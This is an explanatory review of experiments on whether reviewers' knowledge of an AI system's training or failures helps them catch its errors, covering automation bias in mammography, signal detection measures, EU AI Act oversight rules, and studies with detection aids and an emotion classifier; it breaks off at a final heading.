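# How reviewers' beliefs about a model's training affect which of its errors they catch

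## What reviewers can know about training, and how error-catching is measured

Organisations that use AI systems for consequential work usually have somebody check the output. Radiologists look again at scans that software has already rated, and programmers read code that a language model wrote. A reviewer, or overseer, is a person or AI system that checks a model's output and can accept, correct or reject it. Most reviewers have heard something about how the developers built the model, such as that specialists labelled its data or that somebody tampered with it. Training information is anything a reviewer learns about a model's data, labels, rewards or training process. The question is whether training information helps reviewers catch the model's mistakes, and which ones.

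It is not obvious whether telling reviewers about a model's training helps them catch its errors. A hospital's software might, for example, have learned only from scans made on one manufacturer's machines. A radiologist who knows this may look harder at scans from other machines, where errors are more likely, and catch more of them. If the hospital instead stresses that senior specialists labelled every training image, the same radiologist may check less carefully and miss errors. A radiologist who hears only that "the data were poor" may distrust all the software's ratings and start to reject good ones along with bad.

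Distrust also doesn't reliably make people vigilant. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on why people rely on machines, cites an experiment in which people monitored an automatic system whose reliability stayed constant. Those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the system's failures, while low scorers, who would be expected to be more watchful, detected 18.7%.

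### Five beliefs about a model

"Knowing how a model was trained" can mean several things, and they give a reviewer quite different help.

A reviewer's belief that the training data were good or bad is a reason to have more or less trust in the model's output as a whole, but it doesn't indicate which outputs to doubt.

In principle, a belief that training left a specific flaw is much more useful. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier has learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because doctors tend to place rulers beside moles that worry them. A reviewer who knows this can check photographs with rulers for harmless moles rated as cancer.

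Reviewers may also have a belief about how often the model is wrong, whatever the cause. This belief concerns the model's performance rather than its training. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told one group of students that an AI's recommendations were 20% wrong and another group that they were 80% correct, which means the same thing. Reviewers also form such beliefs on their own by watching a system succeed or fail.

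A reviewer may know only that a machine produced the work. A provenance label, which states who or what produced a piece of work, can have little effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment that attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy about equally under either label.

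Finally, a reviewer may believe that developers rewarded the model for something specific, such as giving answers that people rate highly, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reviewer still has to work out what mistakes that reward would encourage, and then recognise one.

Lee and See sort the information behind trust in a similar way, into performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates), and purpose (why its designers built it). An error rate belongs under performance, and facts about data or a learned flaw fit best under process. The reward is closest to purpose, though designers may reward something other than what they intend. Lee and See also note that people reason from one kind of information to another, for instance by estimating performance from an understanding of the process. Reviewers who use training information to catch errors rely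 on this kind of inference. They can fail because they predict the wrong errors, or because they predict the right ones but cannot see them in the output.

Two of their terms help distinguish these beliefs. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches a system's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is "overtrust", and trust that falls short of it is "distrust". Functional specificity is how much trust varies between a system's parts or functions. Knowing an accurate error rate can improve calibration, but it doesn't improve specificity unless someone breaks the rate down by type of case. Knowing about a particular flaw affects specificity directly.

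### Automation bias

Whatever they believe about a model's training, reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Accepting output that is wrong is called over-reliance. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and Lee and See give a maritime case. After a fault in its automated navigation system, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew intervening.

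Sánchez's review treats a 2023 mammography experiment as the clearest estimate of the bias in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but there was no such product, and the experimenters had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These were planted errors, meaning errors that experimenters put into the material to see whether reviewers find them.

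| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, but all did far worse with wrong ones, although the drop was smaller for more experienced readers. Even the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to Inside Precision Medicine, misrated more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced readers were especially prone to follow a suggestion that made the image look more suspicious than it was. They scored 4.0 on the experiment's index of bias for such cases, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

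Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the gap of some 60 points among inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. An eye-tracking study in the same review does have an unaided baseline. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had failed to flag, their median detection was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The study was small, and its organisers deliberately enriched the test set with errors, but it isolates the harm better. It also concerns a different mistake, the AI's failure to flag a cancer.

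Neither study varied what the readers knew about training. Dratsch and colleagues measured how many wrong suggestions readers corrected. Their design instilled only a belief about performance, which readers formed from seeing ten correct suggestions in a row.

One randomised trial in Sánchez's review partly addresses whether knowing more about AI in general helps reviewers catch errors. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some then received ordinary suggestions from a language model, while others received suggestions with serious deliberate errors in three of six cases. The physicians who got the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect them. How much it helped is unknown, because the trial included no physicians who had not taken it.

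### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

If reviewers reject more wrong outputs after a briefing about training, that alone doesn't show that the briefing made them better reviewers. They may be rejecting more correct outputs too. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but doesn't distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, deals with this problem. It applies wherever people must tell two kinds of item apart on imperfect evidence, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection, jury verdicts and factory inspection among its uses. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for the oversight of AI in particular. In this setting a wrong output is the signal and a rejection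 is the reviewer's report of having found one. Two proportions describe the reviewer's performance:

- the hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects;
- the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, and that the reviewer rejects the output when the strength of this impression passes a threshold. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions than correct ones on average, but the two distributions overlap. H and F therefore depend on both how far apart the distributions are and where the reviewer sets the threshold.

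To separate the two, researchers convert each proportion into a z score. Picture the bell-shaped normal curve with its middle at zero and distances marked in standard deviations. The z score of a proportion is the point on that scale with that proportion of the curve to its left. Half of the curve lies to the left of zero, so z(0.5) = 0; about 84% lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet will do the conversion. Then

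d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is sensitivity: how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, whatever the general readiness to reject. At zero the reviewer cannot tell them apart at all. The second, c, is the threshold, or criterion. It is zero when the reviewer leans neither way, positive when the reviewer needs strong evidence before rejecting, and negative when the reviewer rejects readily. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for what is here the hit rate, a frequent source of confusion.)

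An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A model produces 200 outputs, 40 wrong and 160 correct. A reviewer with no briefing rejects 24 of the wrong ones and 16 of the correct ones, so H is 0.60 and F is 0.10. The other rows of the table show three possible results after the reviewer hears something about the model's training.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 40) | Correct outputs rejected (of 160) | d′ | c |
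|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 24 | 16 | 1.54 | 0.51 |
| More suspicious | 32 | 39 | 1.54 | −0.07 |
| Better at telling errors | 32 | 16 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Attention redirected | 24 (18 briefed, 6 other) | 16 | 1.54 | 0.51 |

The suspicious reviewer and the improved reviewer catch the same 32 errors, so counting only hits would make the two briefings look equal. But the suspicious reviewer has only lowered the threshold for rejecting an output, without learning anything about which outputs are wrong, and so rejects 23 more good outputs. The share of all 200 decisions that are right falls from 84% to 76.5% for the suspicious reviewer and rises to 88% for the improved reviewer.

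Suspicion can still be useful. Catching eight more errors is worth 23 more false alarms if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a needless rejection, as it may well do in cancer screening. But an employer could get the same result by telling reviewers to be stricter, without telling them anything about the model's training. Stanislaw and Todorov report this effect in courtrooms, where the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they distinguished the guilty from the innocent.

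The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the briefing describes the kind of error that makes up 20 of the 40 errors, and the other 20 are of other kinds. Without a briefing, the reviewer catches 12 of each. With it, the reviewer looks for the described kind and catches 18 of those, but only 6 of the rest. The totals are the same as before, and so are d′ and c, but the reviewer now misses 14 of the 20 undescribed errors instead of 8. Only a separate hit rate for each kind of error shows the change. If an experiment planted only errors of the described kind, the hit rate would rise from 60% to 90% and the briefing would look successful.

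The same reasoning applies roughly to the mammography results. A radiologist who misrates an image after a correct suggestion must have rejected that suggestion, which counts as a false alarm. Inexperienced readers did this for 20.3% of correct suggestions, and they corrected 19.8% of wrong ones. On these averages, they overrode the supposed AI about as often when it was right as when it was wrong, which puts their d′ near zero. It is about 0.2 for moderately experienced readers and about 0.8 for very experienced ones. These values are lower bounds, because a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category, and the experiment's accuracy score doesn't count that rejection. Even so, the benefit of experience seems to be mostly better discrimination, because the false-alarm rates of the three groups differ by less than three percentage points.

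The measure d′ is independent of the threshold only if the impressions from wrong and from right outputs both follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that simple accept-or-reject tasks cannot test this; reviewers would have to grade their confidence. In a small experiment, a reviewer might find all three of three planted errors, which makes H equal to 1 and its z score infinite. One common repair adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of wrong and correct outputs before calculating the rates. Researchers must also know which outputs are wrong. They know this when they plant the errors themselves, but Langer and colleagues point out that reviewers also look for unfair outputs, and there the researcher first has to choose a standard of fairness.

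In experiments that apply these measures to AI output, what people learn beforehand seems to matter. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which participants checked information an AI had extracted. One experiment varied what participants read before starting, and the other varied how the screen presented the information. Both changes affected how well participants detected errors.

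### What European law expects overseers to understand

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under the Act's *Article 14* (European Commission), providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

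Article 14 does not mention training. The nearest provision is in the European Commission's *Article 13*, which covers the instructions that accompany a system. These must give performance information, including the level of accuracy to expect and the known circumstances that may affect it, but they need to give relevant information about the training, validation and testing data only "when appropriate".

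None of these requirements is binding yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An annotated edition of *Article 14* gives the same dates for that article.

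The results for the physicians with 20 hours of AI-literacy training make it doubtful that awareness of automation bias does much to reduce it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act puts the duty on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Vicente and Matute add that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the competence overseers need. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no minimum hit rate and no limit on false alarms.

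## Observers told why a detection aid makes mistakes

Article 14 presupposes that understanding a system's limitations helps its overseers. If so, people who know why a system errs should be better at catching its errors. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) came close to testing this two decades before the Act. Students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid helped them, and the researchers told some of them why it might make mistakes.

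Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues told students that the aid was a routine someone had written to scan each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being, according to *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), their US Army report on related experiments. The aid then showed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. It had no training in the machine-learning sense, so the nearest equivalent here to knowing about a flaw that training left in a model is knowing why the routine errs. This is process information in Lee and See's sense.

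### High trust, then distrust

In the three studies of 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues found that students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. But students who knew why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

The army report has figures for the first two steps. In one experiment, students were told that their aid was not perfect and then guessed how many errors it would make on 200 slides. Those who expected to see a previous participant's answers guessed 46 on average. Those who expected help from the contrast detector guessed 14, which would make it right about 93% of the time. Even a good detector that is right 90% of the time would make 20 errors, more than these students expected.

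In other experiments, students saw each slide for about three-quarters of a second and gave their own answer before seeing the detector's. After 200 slides, some learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. When asked for their reasons in one of these experiments, 23% of participants said they trusted the aid less than themselves. About one in six of those with an automated aid felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves, so trust was not the only reason for the choice.

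People may lose more trust in an aid when it makes an error they would not have made themselves. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants did a memory task with an automated aid and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. The aid's failures reduced trust more when the final answer was wrong, and marginally more when the participant had already succeeded alone. A student who has plainly seen the soldier has also succeeded alone when the detector reports "absent".

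Feedback can also remedy this distrust. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, a later summary of the research, students who didn't see the aid's individual decisions stopped underusing it when they got continuous feedback comparing its performance with theirs. This feedback has an advantage over an explanation because it depends on how good the aid really is.

Students relied on the detector too much, rather than too little, when they saw its verdict before answering. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students viewed 226 slides, either unaided or with a detector they knew to be right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Those with a detector tended to over-rely on it at every level of accuracy. They erred 27% of the time when it was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. There were only two possible answers, so an error meant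 accepting a wrong verdict or rejecting a correct one. Students therefore had a hit rate of roughly 73% for catching the detector's mistakes and a false-alarm rate of roughly 13%.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions to automation bias, which they expect only when people see the detector's verdict before they decide. But the versions also measured different things. One counted errors slide by slide, while the other recorded a single bet on ten slides, made after the student had seen the detector's whole record.

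### Explaining an error and excusing it

Learning the reason for the errors restored students' trust, possibly because it made the errors predictable. For example, students who learn that shadows can fool a contrast detector can doubt it on slides with deep shadow and accept its results on open ground. Or the reason may only have led students to excuse the errors as understandable mistakes in an otherwise sound detector.

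Explanations that make a detector's errors predictable are hard to separate from those that merely excuse them, because both can raise reliance on the detector. In an invented example, a detector is wrong on 40 of 200 slides. Without an explanation, a student overrides it on 60 slides and catches 24 of its errors. With an explanation that makes errors predictable, the student might override it on only 40 slides and catch 30 errors. With one that merely excuses them, the student might also override it on 40 slides but catch only 18. Reliance rises from 70% to 80% of slides in both cases, but the share of errors caught rises from 60% to 75% with the first explanation and falls to 45% with the second.

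Dzindolet and colleagues measured trust and reliance in their 2003 report, and both can rise under either interpretation. To distinguish the interpretations, an experimenter would have to record which verdicts students reject and sort the slides by whether the explanation applies to them. It would also help to give one group an uninformative reason, such as "no computer program is perfect." If reliance rose just as much in that group, the content of the explanation would hardly matter.

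The rise in unwarranted trust favours the second reading, because a student who could foresee a poor aid's errors would expect many of them and have grounds to rely on it less. This isn't conclusive, since a student might get better at spotting the errors that the explanation covers and still trust the aid too much elsewhere. The task also gave students little chance to use the explanation. If they saw the slides as briefly as in the related experiments, they could not go back and inspect a suspicious shadow.

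Later experiments also give reason to doubt that knowing more about an aid makes its errors easier to catch. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used an aid that recommended a left or right manoeuvre and was wrong on eight trials. Those with a more transparent version followed its wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that transparency helped. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who learned the false-alarm rate of a target-recognition system trusted it more, whether the rate was low or high. A high rate was not necessarily a reason to trust the system less, since its overall reliability was the same in both cases.

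### Being told about failures and experiencing them

Seeing the aid fail made the Oklahoma students distrust it, which Dzindolet and colleagues treated as a problem when the aid was good. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied whether the same experience could serve as training. Its experiments used a simulated spacecraft life-support system, in which valves leak, block or stick and sensors fail. An automated aid raises an alarm and names the fault. The operator can check this diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see their readings, and then orders a repair.

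In an early experiment of the series, all participants knew that the aid might fail, but only half of them met wrong diagnoses during practice. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) reports that this half checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did. They did not check more while the aid reported no fault. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants still followed a wrong diagnosis when one came.

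Bahner and colleagues then ran the reverse of this experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded. They told everyone that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice. In the test, the aid missed two faults and later gave one wrong diagnosis.

| What happened in the test | Students who had only been warned | Students who had also met missed faults |
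|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had met missed faults requested 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14 for the warned group, and this seems to have helped them at the first missed fault. The warned group caught up after experiencing a miss itself. But neither group learned anything about diagnoses. Students in both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and about three-quarters of them ordered the wrong repair. They had learned only about the kind of failure they had met, which is an example of the functional specificity that Lee and See describe. This specificity is usually useful, since a fault in one function need not mean a fault in another, but here it left the students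 vulnerable to wrong diagnoses.

The groups were very small. The study compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience, so it can't show what effect the warning itself had. The students heard only that the aid could fail, not why. No study in this series compared experiencing a failure with getting a good explanation of one.

In the larger 2012 experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 88 engineering students work with a version of the aid that also carried out the repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. For half of the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. All then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted this last diagnosis.

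| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

An early failure therefore made students better at catching a later one of the same kind, but nearly all of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by only one student (3 against 2), which is too little to show that the effect lasts.

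The students' checking suggests that an early failure has a lasting effect. In the long sessions, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking did not fall back as trust returned. Students who had seen the failure looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Trust can evidently recover without people checking less, so the trust that an explanation restores is a poor guide to how many errors people will catch.

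Some participants opened the right readings but still missed the error. Of the 11 students who accepted the last wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading that contradicted it. The experimenters then stopped the simulation and asked what they had seen, and 4 of the 5 could not report it correctly. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow was much lower. Only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had the same problem. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had also opened all the necessary readings, but they spent less time on each than those who noticed the error.

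Unlike the 2003 camouflage studies, these experiments counted how many errors people caught. Bahner and colleagues did not count how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so the hit rate can't be compared with a false-alarm rate. It seems unlikely that the students simply became more willing to reject diagnoses, because those who had seen a failure gathered more evidence about the kind of output that had failed.

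### From detection aids to language models

The distinction between explaining an error and excusing it applies to language models. People often hear that these models invent references because they learn to produce plausible text. A reviewer who hears this may look up every reference, or may dismiss a false one as a harmless quirk. An experiment that measured only reviewers' trust in the model would not show which had happened.

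The effect of experience was specific to the type of error. This probably matters more for language models than for the Berlin aid, which could fail to raise an alarm or name the wrong fault. The contrast detector was simpler still. It gave one verdict per slide and could only miss a soldier or report one who wasn't there. A single answer from a language model can contain a factual error, a bad inference and an important omission, and a reviewer may accept parts of it and reject others. If practice with missed alarms didn't help people catch wrong diagnoses, there is little reason to expect practice with invented references to help them catch faulty reasoning.

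These numbers don't apply to language models, because a language model supplies arguments along with its answer, while a red or green circle contained nothing that could persuade a student who had seen otherwise. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. The explanations also differ in quality, because someone who builds a contrast detector can work out its likely errors from the rule it follows, while a developer who attributes a language model's errors to its training is often offering a hypothesis.

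The Berlin students also found out about their mistakes quickly. After a wrong repair, the warning light stayed red and they had to control the system by hand. A reviewer who passes a false claim in a long report may never learn of the mistake, and so may not have the kind of experience that made these students check more carefully.

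## Users shown the data and labels behind an emotion classifier

The contrast detector in the camouflage experiments had no training data, so its users could learn only about the rule it followed. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed people a system's supposed training data and varied its quality. Their 430 online participants tried "Emotion Reader AI", a website said to recognise facial expressions in social media pictures. They read that the system had learned from nearly 10,000 images, which more than 500 volunteers had tagged, each with one of seven labels such as joy or fear. As in the mammography experiment, there was no AI, and the researchers made up the output.

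### From good labels to trust

Each participant saw a snapshot of face images labelled "happy" or "sad". For 219 participants, every label was correct. For the other 211, half of the happy faces and half of the sad faces had the wrong label. With only two possible labels, this made the labels uninformative, so a model that learned from them could only guess. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of the correct set of labels at 6.10 and that of the half-wrong set at 1.77.

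They then rated how credible, trustworthy, reliable and dependable the training data were. Chen and Sundar call the average of these four ratings perceived training data credibility. Some participants next saw examples of the system at work, and then all participants answered questions about three kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is the belief that a system is competent and reliable, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is willingness to act on its advice.

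Chen and Sundar attribute the labels' effect on trust to the perceived credibility of the data. Accurate labels raised perceived credibility by 3.15 points. Each extra point of credibility was associated with 0.21 points more cognitive trust (belief in the system's competence), 0.46 points more affective trust and 0.63 points more behavioural trust (willingness to follow its advice). Through credibility, accurate labels therefore raised behavioural trust by about two points (3.15 × 0.63) and cognitive trust by about 0.7 (3.15 × 0.21). The labels had no other significant effect on trust.

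The evidence for the first step is stronger, because the researchers chose at random which labels each person saw. They couldn't randomly assign how credible people found the data. Someone who likes new technology may rate both the data and the system generously, which would also make the two ratings rise together. The labels were either perfect or useless, a much larger difference than users are likely to meet in practice. Chen and Sundar ask whether labels that are 90% accurate would be enough to make data seem credible, but they can't tell from this experiment.

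Who did the labelling made no difference. Some participants watched a video of a crowd worker labelling faces, some saw a labelling tool they couldn't use, and others labelled three faces themselves. Chen and Sundar had expected people to think better of data they had helped to label. They suspect that the quality of the labels was so obvious that nothing else mattered.

People who cannot inspect any labels may pay more attention to who trained a system. In *From Input to Interaction*, Kluy, Deml and Roesler (2026) described an AI system to 122 people without AI expertise as having had either low or high human involvement in its training. Participants then used the system for 40 rounds of a task in which they looked for the odd image in a set, if there was one. Describing human involvement as high led to higher ratings of trustworthiness at first and more dependence on the system's answers.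 The difference in ratings disappeared once people had used the system. These results are preliminary, and Kluy and her colleagues suggest that the content of the description may not affect how trustworthy people think the system is.

### After the classifier fails

Chen and Sundar also tested whether a good impression of the data lasts after people see bad results. They showed 140 participants four faces, two white and two Black, all of which the system had classified correctly. Another 144 saw it classify both white faces correctly and both Black faces wrongly. The remaining 146 saw no examples. The table gives estimated cognitive trust, out of seven, for people who found the training data more or less credible.

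| What the system did | Low credibility | Medium credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| All four faces right | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| White faces right, Black faces wrong | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

Without examples, people who thought highly of the data rated the system 2.25 points above those who thought little of it. Seeing four correct answers halved this gap, and seeing the failures on Black faces reduced it to 0.13, statistically no different from zero. The failures mostly lowered ratings among people who thought highly of the data. Those who thought little of it gave about the same rating after seeing the failures as similar people who had seen no examples, presumably because they already expected little from the system.

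The other two kinds of trust, attachment to the system and willingness to follow its advice, were still higher among people who found the data more credible, even when they had seen the system fail on both Black faces. By making the data seem more credible, good labels raised willingness to follow advice by 1.4 to 1.8 points in this group, compared with 2.3 to 3.0 points among people shown no examples. The difference was not statistically significant. Chen and Sundar see a danger of automation bias here. They suggest that participants may have dismissed the two errors as a one-off or given more weight to the data than to the results.

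Two other explanations are possible. For cognitive trust, the researchers kept only 5 of their 12 questions, and all 5 were negatively worded, so the scale measures the absence of distrust. Evidence of racial bias may affect answers to such questions more than stated willingness to use a system. Also, almost 80% of the participants were white, and the system had classified every white face correctly, so some of them may have thought it would work well enough for them.

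The paper's analysis shows only that, after the system failed, people who found the data more credible remained more willing to follow it than those who didn't. This could be true even if everyone had become less willing, so the result doesn't mean that people were as willing as before. Penn State University's own account, *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence*, nevertheless reports that participants' desire to use the system "did not go down" after biased performance. Average willingness across the whole experiment was only 3.06 out of 7.

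Chen and Sundar also argue that seeing a snapshot of training data makes people more vigilant about biased results. Their experiment can't show this, because every participant saw a snapshot. It would have needed a group that saw the system's failures but no training data.

A careful user who had seen the four examples might accept the system's ratings of white faces and check all its ratings of Black faces. Knowing the quality of the labels doesn't help a user choose which ratings to check, because a model trained on accurate labels can still fail on a group that appears in too few of the images. Researchers who ask only about trust in the system as a whole can't tell whether any user trusted its ratings of one group more than the other.

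### Flaws that no single image reveals

The bad labels were easy to spot because each one appeared beside a face that didn't match it. Chen and Sundar, with Eunchae Jang, then studied a flaw that people can see only by comparing many images. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three online experiments with 769 participants in total. In some of the training samples, race and emotion were confounded (they varied together), so a model could learn to use one as a substitute for the other even if every face was labeled correctly.

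A model trained only on happy white faces and sad Black ones may learn to use race to predict emotion. It would then tend to rate smiling Black people as unhappy and sad white people as happy. A reviewer who noticed the pattern in the training data would know which outputs to check, as with the rulers in the skin-cancer photographs.

Most participants did not notice it. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the samples they saw:

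- In the first experiment, happy faces were mostly white and sad faces mostly Black.
- The second left some racial groups out, for instance by using only white faces for both emotions.
- The third compared five samples: happy Black and sad white faces, happy white and sad Black faces, only white faces, only Black faces, and a sample in which race and emotion were not confounded.

The researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, and in all three experiments most participants indicated noticing no bias. Chen had reported a similar result at a 2024 conference, according to Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications* (2024). Users in that study judged a sample of happy white and unhappy Black faces to be as biased as a balanced one.

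Most participants in the first two experiments were white, but the third had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to perceive bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Data with happy Black faces and unhappy white faces confounds race with emotion to the same degree and would encourage the opposite errors, so someone looking for confounds would have objected to both sets. Black participants therefore probably reacted more to the negative portrayal of their own group than to the statistical problem, although that reaction could still lead them to check the right outputs.

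Sundar told Rogers, in *PSU study*, that participants were thinking about whether the faces were happy or sad, because the system was meant to recognise this, and not about race. He also blames the "machine heuristic", a belief that machines are objective and don't make mistakes. Under either explanation, a person could know that a biased sample produces a biased model and still not notice that the sample is biased.

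Participants mainly perceived bias when they saw the system misclassify Black faces. According to Chen, they then ignored the training data and judged the system by its results. This is sensible when errors are easy to recognise, as when a system calls a smiling person sad. Judging by results would be much harder for predictions about who will pass the bar exam or repay a loan. Even with faces, not everyone who saw the errors was convinced that the system was biased. In the 2023 experiment, people who saw it misclassify both Black faces and classify both white faces correctly rated its racial bias at 4.07 out of 7 on average, close to the middle of the scale. Those who saw it classify all four faces correctly rated it 1.70.

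### When someone describes the data

People take account of the racial make-up of training data when a designer points it out. In a 597-person experiment, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that participants expected the system to be fairer and trusted it more when they saw cues about racial diversity in either the data or the people who labelled them.

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, gave people much fuller descriptions of the training data. Their 27 participants considered four hypothetical systems, which recommended bail decisions, recognised facial expressions, assessed university applicants and identified speakers. For each system, participants could open a set of questions and answers about how its developers had collected the data, whom the data represented and their known problems. The descriptions for the bail and facial-expression systems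 contained clear warning signs, such as small samples, unbalanced demographics and earlier problems with the data. The data described for the other two systems were relatively balanced.

Participants trusted systems less, and rated them less fair, when shown signs that the data was flawed. Median trust was 26.5 for these systems and 31 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. Fairness ratings were 17.5 and 22.5, on a scale from 4 to 28. People with machine learning experience did not differ significantly from beginners. In interviews, 12 of the 27 said that the demographic information clearly showed them possible biases in the data.

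These participants had several advantages over people who looked at a sample of faces. Bar charts gave them the proportions, so they could read that a sample was, say, 90% white instead of having to notice it themselves. The descriptions also mentioned some problems outright, and the researchers asked them to study the material. Participants spent an average of 31 minutes on the four descriptions and questionnaires before an interview that covered fairness, whereas the entire 2023 Emotion Reader study took about ten minutes.

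Participants could also succeed more easily in the interviews, because nobody tested whether the biases they reported would cause errors. One participant with machine-learning experience noticed that most candidates in the admissions data were from Canada, concluded that the model would favour Canadian students, and thought its errors would be easy to predict. But the admissions system was one of the two with supposedly balanced data. The participant may have found an imbalance that the researchers had overlooked or may have raised a false alarm, and there was no model to check against.

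Some participants changed their trust for reasons that had little bearing on errors. Five said they trusted a system more simply because it came with an explanation. Another had imagined that a clever algorithm prepared the data, and lost confidence on learning that people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had done it. The study had no group that saw the systems without explanations, so it shows that people distinguish good descriptions from bad ones, but not how either compares with having no description.

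In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) asked 39 people to use such descriptions to criticise an automated hiring system. The accuracy of the criticisms could depend on whether the information was presented as a story or as questions and answers. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), a study of 32 people, found that more detailed descriptions increased perceived understanding, trust and perceived fairness, but took more mental effort to read. Criticising a system accurately is closer to catching its errors than rating trust in it is, but a person can correctly describe a bias in hiring data and still approve the wrong candidate.

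### What people did when the AI was wrong

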